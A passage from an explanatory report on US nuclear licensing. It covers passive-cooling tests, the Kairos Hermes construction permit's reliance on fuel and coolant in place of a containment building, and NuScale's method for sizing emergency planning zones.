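For the US460, NuScale simulated only the hardest cases and concluded that the old probabilities still applied. The NRC staff checked the inputs and ranges. NuScale also raised the failure probability of both systems tenfold and found no effect on the frequency of core damage or large releases. Even then, functional failure was apparently much rarer in the model than valves failing to open.

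A European method known as RMPS works in much the same way. Its weak point is the choice of distributions, which often relies on expert judgement because there isn't enough data. An Indian method, APSRA, tries to avoid this problem. It first finds the combinations of conditions at which the system fails, then traces each condition to a physical cause, such as a leaking valve that lets in gas. Analysts can often find failure data for these causes. Neither method helps if the computer model leaves out physics that matters. NuScale's early analyses, for example, would have run without error even if boron separation had been left out. The 3/*n* rule also applies to simulations, but 3,000 successful runs support a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 only for the plant as modelled.

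### Tests on whole reactors

The best check on such a model is to deliberately cut off a real reactor's cooling. On 3 April 1986, engineers at Argonne National Laboratory did this twice with EBR-II, a sodium-cooled research reactor in Idaho that produced 62.5 megawatts of heat. In the first test, they disabled the automatic shutdown and switched off the main coolant pumps at full power. The coolant leaving the core became about 200°C hotter within about a minute. The heat made the core's materials expand, more neutrons escaped, and the reaction died away. Power fell close to zero in about five minutes, and the fuel was undamaged. Later that day, again from full power, they stopped the flow that carried heat away from the reactor's sodium. The reactor warmed up slowly and shut itself down again. Both results were close to the engineers' predictions.

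In 2023, China tested the HTR-PM, a commercial-scale plant in Shandong province. It has two helium-cooled reactors, each designed for 250 megawatts of heat, with TRISO fuel in graphite balls. The designers' limit for the fuel in an accident is 1,620°C, and they calculated that the decay heat would escape through the graphite and the vessel wall without any emergency cooling. In August and September, engineers cut off the cooling of each reactor in turn while it was running at 200 megawatts. Both cooled naturally, and temperatures became stable within about 35 hours. The instruments measured temperatures in the structures around the fuel, so the fuel temperature has only been calculated. The tests also started from 80 per cent of design power, so there was correspondingly less decay heat to remove.

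These tests are very weak statistical evidence, because two clean trials are compatible with a failure probability as high as 78 per cent. They are still persuasive because thermal expansion and heat conduction do not fail at random. If the measurements match the model at many points during a test, a developer has good grounds to trust the model in similar conditions. The argument is weaker for a valve, because one that works in a test can still stick later.

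NuScale has tested its valves, tubes and flow loops separately, but it has not yet had a complete module to test. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards noted in 2020 that some uncertainty about the steam generator would remain until someone built and operated one. In 2025 the committee expected the startup and early operation of the first US460 module to show how well the limit on unstable flow works.

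## How Kairos Hermes was credited for its fuel instead of a containment building

Kairos Power, a Californian company, asked to build its Hermes test reactor without a pressure-tight containment like the steel vessel around each NuScale module. The design relies instead on the fuel and coolant to hold the radioactive material. NRC staff accepted this approach for a construction permit in *Safety Evaluation Related to the Kairos Power LLC Construction Permit Application* (2023).

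### From the fuel kernel to the site boundary

Hermes is to produce 35 megawatts of heat and no electricity in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Its coolant is Flibe, a molten mixture of lithium fluoride and beryllium fluoride that works near atmospheric pressure. The fuel pebbles float in the salt, and each is a carbon sphere containing a shell-shaped layer of TRISO particles. A pump normally moves the hot salt to a radiator, which releases the heat to the outside air.

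A radioactive atom formed in the fuel would have to pass several barriers to reach the public, and Kairos does not take credit for all of them.

| Barrier | Credit in Kairos's accident analysis |
|---|---|
| Uranium kernel | Slows the escape of radioactive atoms |
| Carbon and silicon carbide coatings | Intact coatings stay intact throughout the accident, but some particles start out defective |
| Carbon of the pebble | Protects the particles from mechanical damage, but releases all its tritium at the start |
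| Flibe | Dissolves and holds many elements, but not gases or the most volatile metals |
| Piping, and the gas space above the salt | None |
| Reactor building | Some airborne particles settle inside, but all the air escapes within two hours, unfiltered |
| Distance | Wind dilutes what escapes before it reaches the boundaries at 250 and 800 metres |

Kairos also receives credit in how its piping is classified. *Preliminary chapters of Hermes SE* (Beasley, 2023), a staff draft sent to the ACRS, contrasts Hermes with water-cooled plants, where the coolant piping usually counts as a barrier. Since Kairos does not rely on the Hermes piping to retain anything, it can class the piping as non-safety-related and build it to an ordinary industrial code. If a pipe breaks, features that stop siphoning keep enough salt in the vessel to cover the pebbles.

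### Performance criteria in place of a pressure-tight building

When a pipe breaks in a water-cooled plant, hot, pressurized water flashes into steam, so the containment must withstand a sudden rise in pressure. It must also be nearly airtight. A typical leakage limit is about 0.1 per cent of the air inside per day, or less than one part in 10,000 in the first two hours, compared with all of it in the Hermes analysis.

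Hermes has no pressurised water in its cooling circuit to drive a release of radioactive material. SECY-18-0096, a 2018 paper from NRC staff to the Commission, proposed a way to judge functional containment, in which barriers other than a containment building limit releases. The designer sets performance criteria for each category of event, from normal operation to accidents beyond the design basis, and designs each component to meet all the criteria that apply to it. The Commission approved the approach. A designer who uses it must still meet the dose limits, but no longer needs a particular kind of building to do so.

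Kairos used functional containment without the paper's event categories. It analysed a single maximum hypothetical accident, as NRC guidance for non-power reactors recommends, and derived two main criteria from it, which limit how much radioactive material the fuel may release and how much may circulate in the salt. The guidance had no criteria for a functional containment, so the NRC staff used the relevant ones for ordinary containment buildings.

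The two kinds of containment also need different checks. Operators of a conventional plant can pump air into the building and measure how fast it leaks. Hermes's operators could not test millions of tiny fuel coatings this way, but they could measure the radioactivity of the salt and the gas above it. A rise would reveal failing coatings while the reactor is running, giving earlier warning than an occasional leak test. These measurements would not show how the remaining coatings would behave at accident temperatures.

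### The maximum hypothetical accident, step by step

Kairos's assumed accident begins with a temperature history imposed on the reactor, rather than with the failure of a particular part. This history is meant to be worse than any credible accident could cause. Kairos then traces how radioactive material would move outwards.

1. **Starting inventory.** The salt begins with the most radioactivity that the operating limits will allow. Kairos also assumes that defective particles have lost nothing to the salt beforehand, so it counts some material twice. It calculates the tritium, which forms when neutrons strike the salt, for a reactor running at 50 megawatts instead of 35. It lets tritium build up in the graphite around the core for ten years, although the vessel's design life is four.
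2. **Heating.** The fuel reaches at most 1,150°C, in the first ten minutes. The reactor protection system shuts the reactor down and stops the salt pump, and the passive cooling system works.
3. **Release from the fuel.** No further coatings fail. Most of the material that escapes comes from particles with manufacturing defects or with coatings damaged in normal operation. Kairos releases it all at once, which ignores the radioactive decay that would reduce it over the course of the accident.
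4. **Passage through the salt.** Gases and highly volatile metals go straight through. Other elements stay in the salt except for the portion that evaporates or leaves in droplets when bubbles burst at the surface.
5. **Release from the carbon and graphite.** All the tritium in the pebbles and all the radioactive argon in the graphite escape immediately. Tritium diffuses out of the structural graphite for 24 hours, and then the rest escapes at once.
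6. **Escape from the building.** The air carries the material outside within two hours, less the particles that settle.

Kairos then calculated the dose to a person 250 metres away over the first two hours, and to a person 800 metres away over 30 days. The limit in both cases is 25 rem to the whole body and 300 rem to the thyroid. The NRC staff called the results "substantially below" these limits but did not repeat the figures from Kairos's safety report. Kairos's preliminary emergency-planning analysis found no release that would give an offsite dose above 1 rem to the whole body or 5 rem to the thyroid, which suggests that the whole-body dose would be at most 1/25 of the limit.

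The third step depends on diffusion, the slow movement of atoms through a solid. For a kernel of radius *r* that starts with its material evenly spread, the standard formula for the fraction *F* that has escaped after time *t* is:

*F* ≈ 6√(τ/π) − 3τ, where τ = *Dt*/*r*²

*D* measures how fast a given element moves, and rises steeply with temperature. About 3 per cent of the element has escaped when τ is 0.0001, and about 31 per cent when τ is 0.01. Above 0.155, when about 87 per cent has escaped, Kairos switches to a formula for long times. A bare kernel therefore slows a release but does not prevent it, so retention depends mostly on the coatings. Staff compared Kairos's formulas with published ones and found them equivalent. The necessary data existed for only four elements (caesium, strontium, silver and krypton), so Kairos grouped each of the others with the one it behaved most like.

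### What the assumed accident leaves out

The accident is "maximum" only under certain assumptions. Kairos assumed that shutdown and cooling work, and it did not assume that everything in the core escapes. It treated several worse events as ruled out by the design, including a failure to shut down, the loss of more than one of the four cooling trains, and any contact between salt and water that affected a safety function. The staff accepted these exclusions for a preliminary design. For instance, they reasoned that the salt's pressure was too low to eject a control element from the core. They accepted several other exclusions subject to later tests or design details.

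Kairos must also show that each accident it analysed is milder than the assumed one. It compares quantities such as fuel temperature with their values in the assumed accident, instead of calculating a dose for each accident. This mostly worked, with two complications.

When a control element withdraws by mistake, the graphite becomes hotter than in the assumed accident. The staff accepted this because the excess lasted only minutes, tritium leaves the graphite slowly, and the calculation predicted no extra fuel failures.

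A salt spill is harder to compare with the assumed accident, which does not include the fine droplets a broken pipe would spray into the building or the pool of evaporating salt it would leave. The staff judged that the assumed accident would still be worse because of its higher temperatures and larger fuel release, but the comparison depends partly on the shape of the rooms where the salt would land, which Kairos had not yet settled. Outside readers cannot repeat the comparison because Kairos's estimate of how much salt would spill is proprietary.

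An earthquake could also shake the pebbles closer together and raise the power. The staff consulted a published study of this effect in HTR-10, a small helium-cooled pebble-bed reactor in China. They expected a smaller effect in Hermes, partly because its pebbles float and would not slump away from the control elements. They still asked for a detailed analysis with the operating-licence application.

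### The evidence for the coatings

The most important assumption is that no additional coatings fail when the fuel heats up. The evidence comes from the US Department of Energy's Advanced Gas Reactor (AGR) programme, which irradiated TRISO particles in a research reactor at Idaho National Laboratory and then heated samples in furnaces.

The first irradiation, AGR-1, ran from 2006 to 2009 with about 300,000 particles, and the instruments detected none whose coatings had all failed. The failure rate in those conditions was probably below about 1 in 100,000, by the 3/*n* rule for a record without failures. The laboratory later heated some of the fuel to 1,600–1,800°C, typically for about 300 hours. The NRC staff relied on combined results from AGR-1 and its successor, AGR-2, which showed only small increases in coating failures up to 1,600°C. That is 450°C hotter than the fuel gets in Kairos's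 assumed accident.

This is far better statistical evidence than NuScale had for its emergency valves, because one irradiation tests hundreds of thousands of particles at once. A few failures would also matter much less. If one particle in every 10,000 were defective and released all its contents, the salt would receive 0.01 per cent of the core's inventory, whereas a single stuck valve can disable half a cooling system.

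Particle failures are not fully independent, though. A fault in one production run could weaken millions of particles, and tests on another manufacturer's particles would not reveal it. The AGR results therefore apply to Hermes only as far as Kairos's fuel matches the tested fuel. AGR-1 used particles coated in laboratory-scale equipment, while AGR-2 included particles from larger industrial equipment. The staff considered Kairos's assumed defect rate reasonable, but noted that the final value would depend on Kairos's fuel specification.

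Hermes also handles its fuel differently from the AGR tests, which used small fixed cylinders of fuel. It circulates pebbles through molten salt and pushes its shutdown elements directly into the pebble bed. Kairos plans to test whether this damages the pebbles. It also plans to inspect each pebble that leaves the core and measure how much of its fuel has been used before recirculating it.

### Cooling without electricity

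The margin between 1,150 and 1,600°C exists only if something removes the decay heat. In Hermes, salt circulates naturally inside the vessel and carries heat to the vessel wall. The heat then crosses a gap to 24 water-filled tubes called thimbles. The water boils, the steam goes into the atmosphere, and tanks refill the thimbles by gravity. The system has four independent trains, each with a tank and six thimbles, and three trains are enough to remove the heat. It needs no electricity or operator action.

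The tanks hold enough water for seven days of cooling, which the NRC staff confirmed with a hand calculation. This is practical because the reactor is small. By a rough estimate, a 35-megawatt core gives off about 70 gigajoules of decay heat in the week after shutdown, enough to boil away about 30 tonnes of water. A large commercial reactor would need about 100 times as much water.

Unlike NuScale's emergency valves, this system does not have to start in an accident. Above a threshold of about 10 megawatts for a fresh core, it runs all the time, and an unexpected change in a tank's water level would reveal a fault. Below the threshold, the reactor loses enough heat to its surroundings without the system, and the thimbles stay dry. The system wastes some heat whenever it runs.

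NRC staff still found several ways the decay heat removal system might fall short. When the reactor passes the threshold, water enters thimbles that are at about 550°C and has to cool them to 100°C without boiling so violently that the flow becomes unstable. A float valve controls the water supply to the thimbles. If it stuck open, water could flood the steam separator, which might reduce the cooling or put large forces on the equipment. Kairos agreed to include both cases in its tests, along with fouling, vibration and metal fatigue.

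The system could also overcool the reactor. Flibe freezes at about 459°C, and frozen salt could block the natural circulation. Kairos aims to prevent freezing for at least 72 hours without operator action. Its example calculations started from full power, when there is the most decay heat to remove. The staff pointed out that this tests overheating and may not be the worst case for freezing. A reactor that has been running just above the threshold has much less decay heat when it shuts down, but its thimbles are already full of water. The final design therefore has to prevent overheating after full-power operation without freezing the salt after low-power operation.

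### What the staff left for the operating licence

Kairos proposed an emergency planning zone that ends at the site boundary. Rules for test reactors allow the NRC to set the zone case by case, and Kairos argued from its preliminary dose estimate that nobody outside the site would need to take protective action. It therefore saw no need for offsite monitoring teams or a separate emergency operations centre. The NRC staff found the preliminary plan sufficient for a construction permit. They disagreed only with Kairos's claim that the requirement to plan how to notify local governments and the public does not apply to a test reactor. The staff said this too is decided case by case, and Kairos's plan did provide for notification.

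The full emergency plan, with its written agreements with local organisations, was one of many items that Kairos could submit later.

| Subject | What the staff accepted in 2023 | What they left for the operating licence |
|---|---|---|
| Accident dose | A preliminary result well below the siting limits | The final calculation, and confirmation that no listed accident is worse |
| Fuel | Assumed defect rates in line with AGR data | The final specification and the pebble tests |
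| Shutdown | A plan to test the shutdown elements | Proof that they go far enough into the packed pebbles |
| Passive cooling | The layout, the sizing and the test plan | Test results, and proof that the salt will not freeze within 72 hours |
| Salt | The principle of limiting its composition and radioactivity | The numerical limits |
| Control room | A commitment to keep operators' doses within 5 rem | The location, ventilation and dose calculation |
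| Security | No plan, because the rules did not yet require one | The security plan |

In the draft that Beasley circulated, the staff also deferred checking the thermodynamic data behind the claim that Flibe retains radioactive material. The coolant's credit as a barrier depends on these data. The staff accepted Kairos's two main computer codes for the permit after their own rough calculations broadly agreed, and planned to look at the codes again later.

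### What the permit shows

The Commission authorised the construction permit on 12 December 2023, and the staff issued it two days later, according to the NRC's *Construction Permit Application Review Documents for Hermes*. Under Part 50, the NRC issued the permit without approving the final design, expecting Kairos to resolve the remaining safety questions by the time it finished building. An applicant can ask for binding approval of particular features at this stage, but Kairos did not.

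The permit shows that the NRC will let a company start building a reactor with a functional containment, and that an applicant can support its case with a bounding accident instead of a full PRA. It is much weaker evidence about a commercial plant. In its letter recommending the permit, quoted by Nuclear Engineering International, the ACRS listed the reactor's low power among its key attributes, along with the fuel, coolant and passive cooling. It also thought a scaled-down plant would be valuable for testing the technology's safety functions, so some of those functions remain to be demonstrated at full scale.

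Kairos reused much of the Hermes safety case for Hermes 2, a plant with two reactors of 35 thermal megawatts each on the same site. It applied in July 2023, and the NRC issued construction permits in November 2024. Hermes 2 keeps the TRISO pebbles, the Flibe and the functional containment, but adds a second salt circuit and a steam system to generate electricity. The reviewers could reuse their conclusions about the fuel, but had to consider new ways for heat, tritium and water to move around the plant. In August 2025, the Tennessee Valley Authority agreed to buy up to 50 megawatts of electricity from Hermes 2. The design the NRC reviewed in 2024 could not generate that much, so the agreement requires a more powerful one, with more decay heat and a larger radioactive inventory.

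Kairos began excavating for the first Hermes in July 2024 and poured the first safety-related concrete in May 2025. In 2023 it had publicly projected operation in 2026, and it later moved the target to 2027. Kairos needs an operating licence before it can load fuel. The NRC project page, last updated on 11 August 2026, lists no milestones for that licence, and the NRC had not announced there that it had found Hermes safe to operate. Because the page covers the construction permit, the missing milestones are only weak evidence that Kairos has not applied.

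### The dispute over missing containment buildings

Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, has long opposed licensing advanced reactors without a strong, leak-tight building. He argues that the safety of TRISO-fuelled reactors depends on consistently good manufacturing, and that a building would still protect the public if the fuel performed worse than expected. He and other critics also worry about chemical reactions. For example, air that enters a hot reactor can burn away graphite and carbon, and the effects are harder to predict than those of heat alone.

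For fuel quality, the NRC staff relied on Kairos's plan to sample its particles statistically during manufacture, and on operating limits on the radioactivity of the salt and gas that will require Kairos to act if coatings fail. For air entering the reactor, they relied on the argon gas above the salt, automatic trips that stop the pump and the radiator's blower, and planned tests to show that the materials can tolerate air for seven days. After that, Kairos would repair the damage or remove the fuel, which the staff thought would probably succeed. The ACRS called the fuel and salt "an effective functional containment" and noted the large margins in the projected doses.

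These replies are convincing about gradual problems, such as a slightly higher defect rate, which the operators would notice and the dose margin could absorb. They are less convincing about several barriers failing together. Hotter fuel releases more material and hotter salt lets more of it evaporate, so both barriers depend on the same cooling system. A containment building would be a more independent layer of defence in depth, because it could still hold material back after the cooling failed. Hermes's small core partly makes up for this, since it contains less material to release and produces less heat to remove.

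That argument is weaker for TerraPower's plant at Kemmerer, Wyoming, which Lyman has criticised more sharply. The plant would produce about 840 megawatts of heat, 24 times as much as Hermes, and it also relies on functional containment. Its coolant is liquid sodium and its fuel is metal in steel tubes, which fail at much lower temperatures than silicon carbide, so the AGR results do not support its reliance on functional containment. Lyman objects that sodium burns in air and that the reactor's power could rise rapidly, with no strong building to contain the consequences.

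TerraPower and other supporters of sodium cooling reply that the coolant stays at low pressure and far below its boiling point, that it chemically binds important radioactive elements such as iodine, and that natural circulation can remove the decay heat. The 1986 tests on EBR-II, another sodium-cooled reactor with metal fuel, support part of this argument. No sodium escaped into air in those tests, so they don't resolve the objection about fire.

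Lyman also objects to the timing. The NRC left its final judgement on Kemmerer's functional containment to the operating licence, as it did for Hermes, and he considers it impractical to add a containment building once the plant is built. The law allows the delay, and the NRC can still refuse a licence. If test results for Hermes were disappointing, the NRC could also limit its power or operating temperature, which would do little harm to a reactor built for experiments. The same limits would reduce a commercial plant's revenue after its owner had spent most of the construction budget, so the NRC would be under much more pressure to accept the design as built.

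## Sizing the emergency planning zone

Kairos could propose an emergency planning zone that ends at the edge of the Hermes site because the NRC sets zones for test reactors case by case. Large commercial plants in the United States must have a zone with a radius of about 10 miles (16 kilometres). A company that wants to build a power reactor with a smaller zone has to show that people outside it would be as well protected as people outside a 10-mile zone. NuScale took almost seven years to get NRC approval for a method of showing this.

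### Where the 10 miles came from

The NRC requires two emergency planning zones around a power reactor. In the plume exposure zone, which extends about 10 miles, authorities prepare to evacuate or shelter people quickly from a passing radioactive cloud. In the ingestion zone, which extends about 50 miles, they prepare to keep people from eating and drinking contaminated food and water. The exact boundaries also depend on roads, terrain and local jurisdictions. NuScale's method covers only the plume zone, because the ingestion zone depends on how people use the land around each site.

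The 10-mile figure comes from NUREG-0396, a 1978 report by a government task force. The task force considered design-basis accidents and much worse ones from WASH-1400, the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, including core melts, containment failures and large releases. According to the NRC Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the task force wanted emergency plans to reduce doses across this full range of accidents, and it had defence in depth in mind when it recommended the distance.

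The distance is based on two dose levels, according to NuScale's *Methodology for Establishing the Technical Basis for Plume Exposure Emergency Planning Zones* (2022). For design-basis accidents, the zone should cover the area where people could receive more than 1 to 5 rem, the range in which the Environmental Protection Agency advises evacuation or sheltering. For severe accidents, it should cover the area where they could receive an acute dose of more than 200 rem, the threshold for early injury. The task force did not calculate how much safety margin the zone should provide. The margins "were qualitatively found adequate as a matter of judgment", according to a 1997 NRC staff paper.

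The NRC adopted the two zones in a 1979 policy statement and made them binding in 1980, after the Three Mile Island accident. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) reviews the offsite plans, and the NRC bases its licensing decision partly on FEMA's findings.

### Why a smaller reactor might not need it

A single distance suited the existing fleet because the plants are similar in their amount of radioactive material, their containments and their dependence on pumps and electricity. But each module in NuScale's first design produces 160 megawatts of heat, about a twentieth of a large reactor's output, so it contains about a twentieth as much short-lived radioactive material.

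A rough calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose that the dose from a plume falls with distance to the power of 1.5, a reasonable approximation for a release near the ground. A release 20 times smaller then gives the same dose at a distance 20^(2/3), or about 7.4, times shorter:

10 miles ÷ 7.4 ≈ 1.4 miles

A small core alone would therefore shrink the zone to between 1 and 2 miles, still well outside most site boundaries. To reduce it further, the developer has to show that accidents would release a smaller fraction of the core, or that the worst ones are too rare to plan for in detail. The developer also has to account for the number of modules, because twelve of them together produce 1,920 megawatts of heat, more than half the output of a large reactor. Most of the benefit of a small core would disappear if one event could damage them all.

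The Nuclear Energy Institute made the industry's case for smaller zones in a 2013 white paper, which NuScale used as its starting point. The institute argued that accidents in small reactors would develop more slowly, and that decades of research pointed to smaller and slower releases than early analyses had assumed. It also said a small zone would be commercially attractive because a reactor could replace an old fossil-fuel plant or stand beside an industrial customer. The NRC has since accepted that the zone around a closed plant can shrink as the hazard falls. In 2014 and 2015 it granted exemptions to several closed plants, including Kewaunee in Wisconsin and Duke Energy's plant in Florida.

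### Gathering and screening the accidents

An applicant can use the method only for a NuScale design. The modules must sit partly under water in a pool below ground level, with no more than 12 to a pool. The plant must be designed for an earthquake with a ground acceleration of 0.5 g, and its safety systems must work for 72 hours without electricity or operator action. The applicant also needs a full probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) that covers internal and external hazards in every operating state.

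NuScale originally offered the method for all advanced reactors in 2020. NRC staff objected, as recorded in NuScale's *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2021). They pointed out that "core damage frequency" has no useful meaning for many reactors with other fuels and coolants, and that a method that sorts accidents by whether the containment holds cannot apply to a design without a conventional containment. NuScale dropped the wider claim instead of supplying the missing guidance. A developer with a functional containment like that of Hermes must therefore justify a small zone another way.

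The applicant first lists every accident sequence in the PRA, grouping all the component faults that could defeat the same system. This grouping matters because the next step removes sequences whose frequency is below a threshold. Without it, an analyst could take a sequence expected 4 times in 10 million years and split it by which valve failed into five equally likely sequences, each expected 8 times in 100 million years, just under the threshold.

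The applicant keeps every non-seismic sequence expected to damage the core at least once in 10 million years of a module's operation. NuScale chose this threshold to match the range of accident frequencies in WASH-1400. Because the threshold applies to core damage, and only some core damage leads to a large release, the screening keeps some accidents that a threshold on releases would remove. When calculating the frequency, the applicant can account for operators following their emergency procedures, but not for further measures they might try in a severe accident, because analysts have found those measures' chances of success hard to estimate.

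If a sequence's best-estimate frequency falls between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the applicant also checks the uncertainty range and keeps the sequence in the analysis if its 95th-percentile frequency reaches 1 in 10 million. The applicant excludes sequences with a best estimate of 1 in 100 million or below without this check.

For each remaining sequence, the applicant examines whether the same event could damage several modules. The event might affect the whole site, disable a shared system, or cause the same fault in identical valves. The same threshold of 1 in 10 million applies to non-seismic accidents involving several modules. The applicant can ignore unrelated random failures that occur in two modules at once.

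Some releases could start without damage to an operating core, for example if workers dropped part of a module during refuelling or the spent-fuel pool lost its cooling. The applicant must show that such an event meets the dose criteria or is milder than an accident already in the analysis. The applicant can leave out the spent-fuel pool if the water would take more than about 10 hours to boil away, the stored fuel cannot start a chain reaction, and operators could detect a leak and replace the lost water. NuScale calculated that the water would take several months to boil down even to the top of the wall that separates the spent fuel from the rest of the pool.

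### From releases to a distance

The applicant divides the remaining core-damage sequences by whether the containment holds, and analyses both outcomes where this is uncertain. The applicant also adds the design-basis source term, an assumed release of radioactive material into an intact containment, however unlikely. A computer code such as MELCOR then simulates how each accident unfolds and what escapes, and another code, MACCS, calculates the doses downwind.

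| Accident | How material escapes | Dose criterion | Exposure time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design-basis source term | Leaks from the intact containment straight into the open air | 1 rem in average weather and 5 rem in 95th-percentile weather | 96 hours |
| Less severe core damage | Leaks from the intact containment | The same | 96 hours |
| More severe core damage | Escapes through a failed or bypassed containment | 200 rem acute dose | 24 hours |

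Under the 95th-percentile weather condition, the wind disperses the material unusually poorly, and doses would be higher only about 5 per cent of the time. The applicant should use at least three years of weather data from the site, preferably five, and take the year that gives the largest dose. The calculation assumes a person who stands outdoors in the worst direction and neither shelters nor leaves, according to NuScale's *Emergency Planning Zone (EPZ), Licensing Topical Report (LTR), ACRS Subcommittee Meeting* (2022).

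These criteria are stricter than those of 1978 for accidents that damage the core but leave the containment intact. The original task force first compared all severe accidents with 200 rem, and used the 1-to-5-rem range only as a further check on the milder ones. The criterion for a failed containment is much weaker than the evacuation guideline. Someone just outside the zone could receive 100 rem, a hundred times the low end of the EPA's range, and the zone would still meet the criterion. The 10-mile zone has the same limitation, because its designers expected authorities to extend protective action beyond the boundary in the worst accidents.

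NuScale withholds the details of how an applicant applies the 200-rem test, but the public version of the method shows that the calculation involves the probability of exceeding that dose at each distance in different weather. It also includes a simple example, which gives a distance of about 0.03 miles (50 metres).

At such short distances, the standard plume model can be unreliable because buildings disturb the wind. An applicant that uses the older version of the model within 500 metres of the reactor must show that the predicted concentrations are at least as high as those from a code the NRC accepts for this purpose. The NRC Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned that within a mile, the timing and chemical form of the release, and the eddies behind buildings, may matter more than distance.

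The applicant then tests the uncertainty in the calculated doses. It repeatedly runs the most frequent sequence with an intact containment and the most frequent one with a failed containment, randomly varying the inputs each time. If an input accounts for more than 5 per cent of the measured variation, the applicant must confirm its best estimate and, if necessary, repeat the analysis. The test is meant to increase confidence in the best estimate, and the applicant does not have to size the zone for the upper end of the range.

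The applicant also reviews defence in depth, using five levels of protection from the IAEA's safety advisory group and seven factors from NRC guidance, such as protection against human error and against failures with a common cause. The fifth level is limiting the harm from a large release, which is also the purpose of an evacuation plan. The review should therefore establish whether the other four levels are strong enough to justify doing less at the fifth. The review is qualitative and does not by itself produce a distance for the zone.

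Finally, the applicant takes the largest of the distances needed to meet the three dose criteria. If all of them fall inside the site, the zone ends at the site boundary.

### Three invented sequences

The screening can determine the size of the zone. In an example with invented figures, the site boundary is 400 metres from the reactor, and the design-basis release meets its criteria at 300 metres.

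| Invented sequence | Best estimate per module-year | 95th percentile | Result | Containment | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 in 10 million | Not needed | In | Intact | 250 metres |
| B | 4 in 100 million | 1.2 in 10 million | In | Failed | 700 metres |
| C | 6 in a billion | Not needed | Out | Failed | Not calculated |

Sequence B requires the largest distance, so the zone extends 700 metres. If the 95th-percentile frequency of B were 9 in 100 million instead, B would be screened out and the zone would end at the site boundary. The analysis would then include no accident with a failed containment. NuScale's method does not require the applicant to add one back if the screening removes them all.

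The check on uncertainty also catches fewer sequences than it seems to. Analysts often describe the uncertainty in a failure rate with a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of high values. The tail raises the mean as well as the 95th percentile, so the ratio between them has a maximum:

95th percentile ÷ mean = exp(1.645σ − σ²/2) ≤ 3.9

NuScale's best estimates are close to means, so a sequence with a frequency below about 2.6 in 100 million can never reach the threshold, however uncertain that frequency is. In the lower part of the range where the method calls for this check, the check therefore always drops the sequence. A reviewer worried about a poorly understood accident in that lower part should examine it directly.

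### The dispute over earthquakes

NuScale treats earthquakes separately because their frequencies are much more uncertain than those of equipment failures. In the 2020 version of the method, an applicant could ignore any earthquake expected less often than once in 100,000 years. The NRC Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reports that the NRC staff rejected this threshold. The staff found that the remaining accidents would not cover a range comparable to the one used to set the 10-mile zone, which included severe accidents with large releases.

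A hypothetical case shows why the 2020 threshold was too lenient. Suppose an earthquake strong enough to threaten the plant happens once in 200,000 years and has a 10 per cent chance of damaging the core. Core damage would then occur 5 times in 10 million years, which is five times the frequency at which the applicant must include any other kind of accident in its analysis. Under the 2020 threshold, the applicant could have left this accident out. NuScale designed its plant to survive moderate earthquakes, so the rare, violent ones are the most likely to damage both the core and the containment.

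NuScale replaced the threshold with a proprietary one. The staff expected earthquakes to dominate the plant's risk, so they devised a "risk gap" test to judge whether the new threshold was adequate. They accepted it with conditions. The committee's letter does not explain how the test works, and without access to the threshold, outside experts cannot check how much earthquake risk the method leaves out.

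Among the eight conditions that the staff attached to the method, those on earthquakes limit where and how an applicant can use the threshold:

- The ground motion expected at the site must be no stronger than the motion for which NuScale certified its design.
- The plant must be as robust as NuScale assumed. Engineers express this as the level of shaking at which they are highly confident, usually 95 per cent, that the chance of failure is low, usually below 5 per cent.
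- The applicant must demonstrate both points when it applies for a licence, and again for the finished plant before it loads fuel.

The check before fuel loading covers differences between the design and the plant as built, such as a tank anchored differently or a heavy crane placed where it could fall on safety equipment. The check also creates a financial risk for the owner, because a disappointing result could invalidate the small zone after the owner has paid for most of the plant.

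The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC Must Act to Ensure the NuScale Reactor Building Will Not Collapse in an Earthquake* describes a formal dissent in which an NRC engineer, Dr Ma, had already challenged the strength of NuScale's reactor building. He called the design incomplete, "with unknown seismic margin", and wanted proof that the building would not collapse at the earthquake level used to test that margin. The NRC dismissed the dissent in April 2021. Andrea Veil, its head of reactor regulation, replied that Commission policy did not require the staff to verify this with 100 per cent certainty. The dissent did not concern the emergency zone, but a zone that depends on the plant's resistance to earthquakes needs good evidence of the building's strength.

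### An approved method without a site

NuScale submitted the first version of its *Methodology for Establishing the Technical Basis for Plume Exposure Emergency Planning Zones* (2015) to the NRC in December 2015. The advisory committee endorsed the third revision in October 2022, and the NRC released its record of the approved version, *NuScale EPZ LTR, TR-0915-17772, Revision 3, -A Version Verification* (2022), on 22 November. Some of the delay came from NuScale's choices, including its attempt to cover all advanced reactors and its lenient earthquake threshold.

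The NRC approved a method for calculating the size of the zone but did not approve a zone for any site. NuScale's *Understanding Emergency Planning Zones* tells customers that US plants "are expected to only need" a zone that extends to the site boundary. That may prove right, but the zone a particular plant needs will depend on its weather, earthquake hazard and completed PRA. The NRC Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards noted that several items that could affect risk were unfinished when the NRC approved NuScale's first design, and the committee expected any future staff review to evaluate their possible impact.

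An applicant will normally use the method when applying to build and operate a plant. One likely early user was the Carbon Free Power Project, which planned a NuScale plant in Idaho. Its backers cancelled the project in November 2023, before applying for a combined licence.

### Clinch River and the general rule

In December 2019, the NRC gave the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) an early site permit for small reactors at Clinch River in Tennessee, although TVA had not yet chosen a reactor. Such a permit settles questions about the site before the company applies to build. TVA used its own method to argue for an emergency planning zone that ended at the site boundary. NRC staff found that this zone would protect the public as well as the larger zones around conventional plants do.

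The permit included an exemption from the 10-mile rule. A later application can use the exemption only if its source term falls within limits set by the NRC, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *NRC Staff Agrees Small Modular Reactors Won't Need Large-Scale Emergency Zones*. In a July 2018 audit, NRC staff found that a plant based on NuScale's design would meet the conditions for a site-boundary zone. TVA has since chosen a different reactor, GE Hitachi's BWRX-300, so the audit does not establish whether the plant it now plans would meet them.

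The NRC also wanted a general rule so that developers would not each need an exemption. It published a proposal in May 2020 and completed the rule, 10 CFR 50.160, in 2023. The rule covers small modular reactors, reactors not cooled by ordinary water, and certain other nuclear facilities. An applicant using the rule draws the zone around the area where a person could receive more than 1 rem in the 96 hours after a release, based on a range of accidents. The applicant also considers how likely the accidents are, how quickly they develop, and whether people would need prompt protective action planned in advance.

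| | NuScale's method | Clinch River permit | 10 CFR 50.160 |
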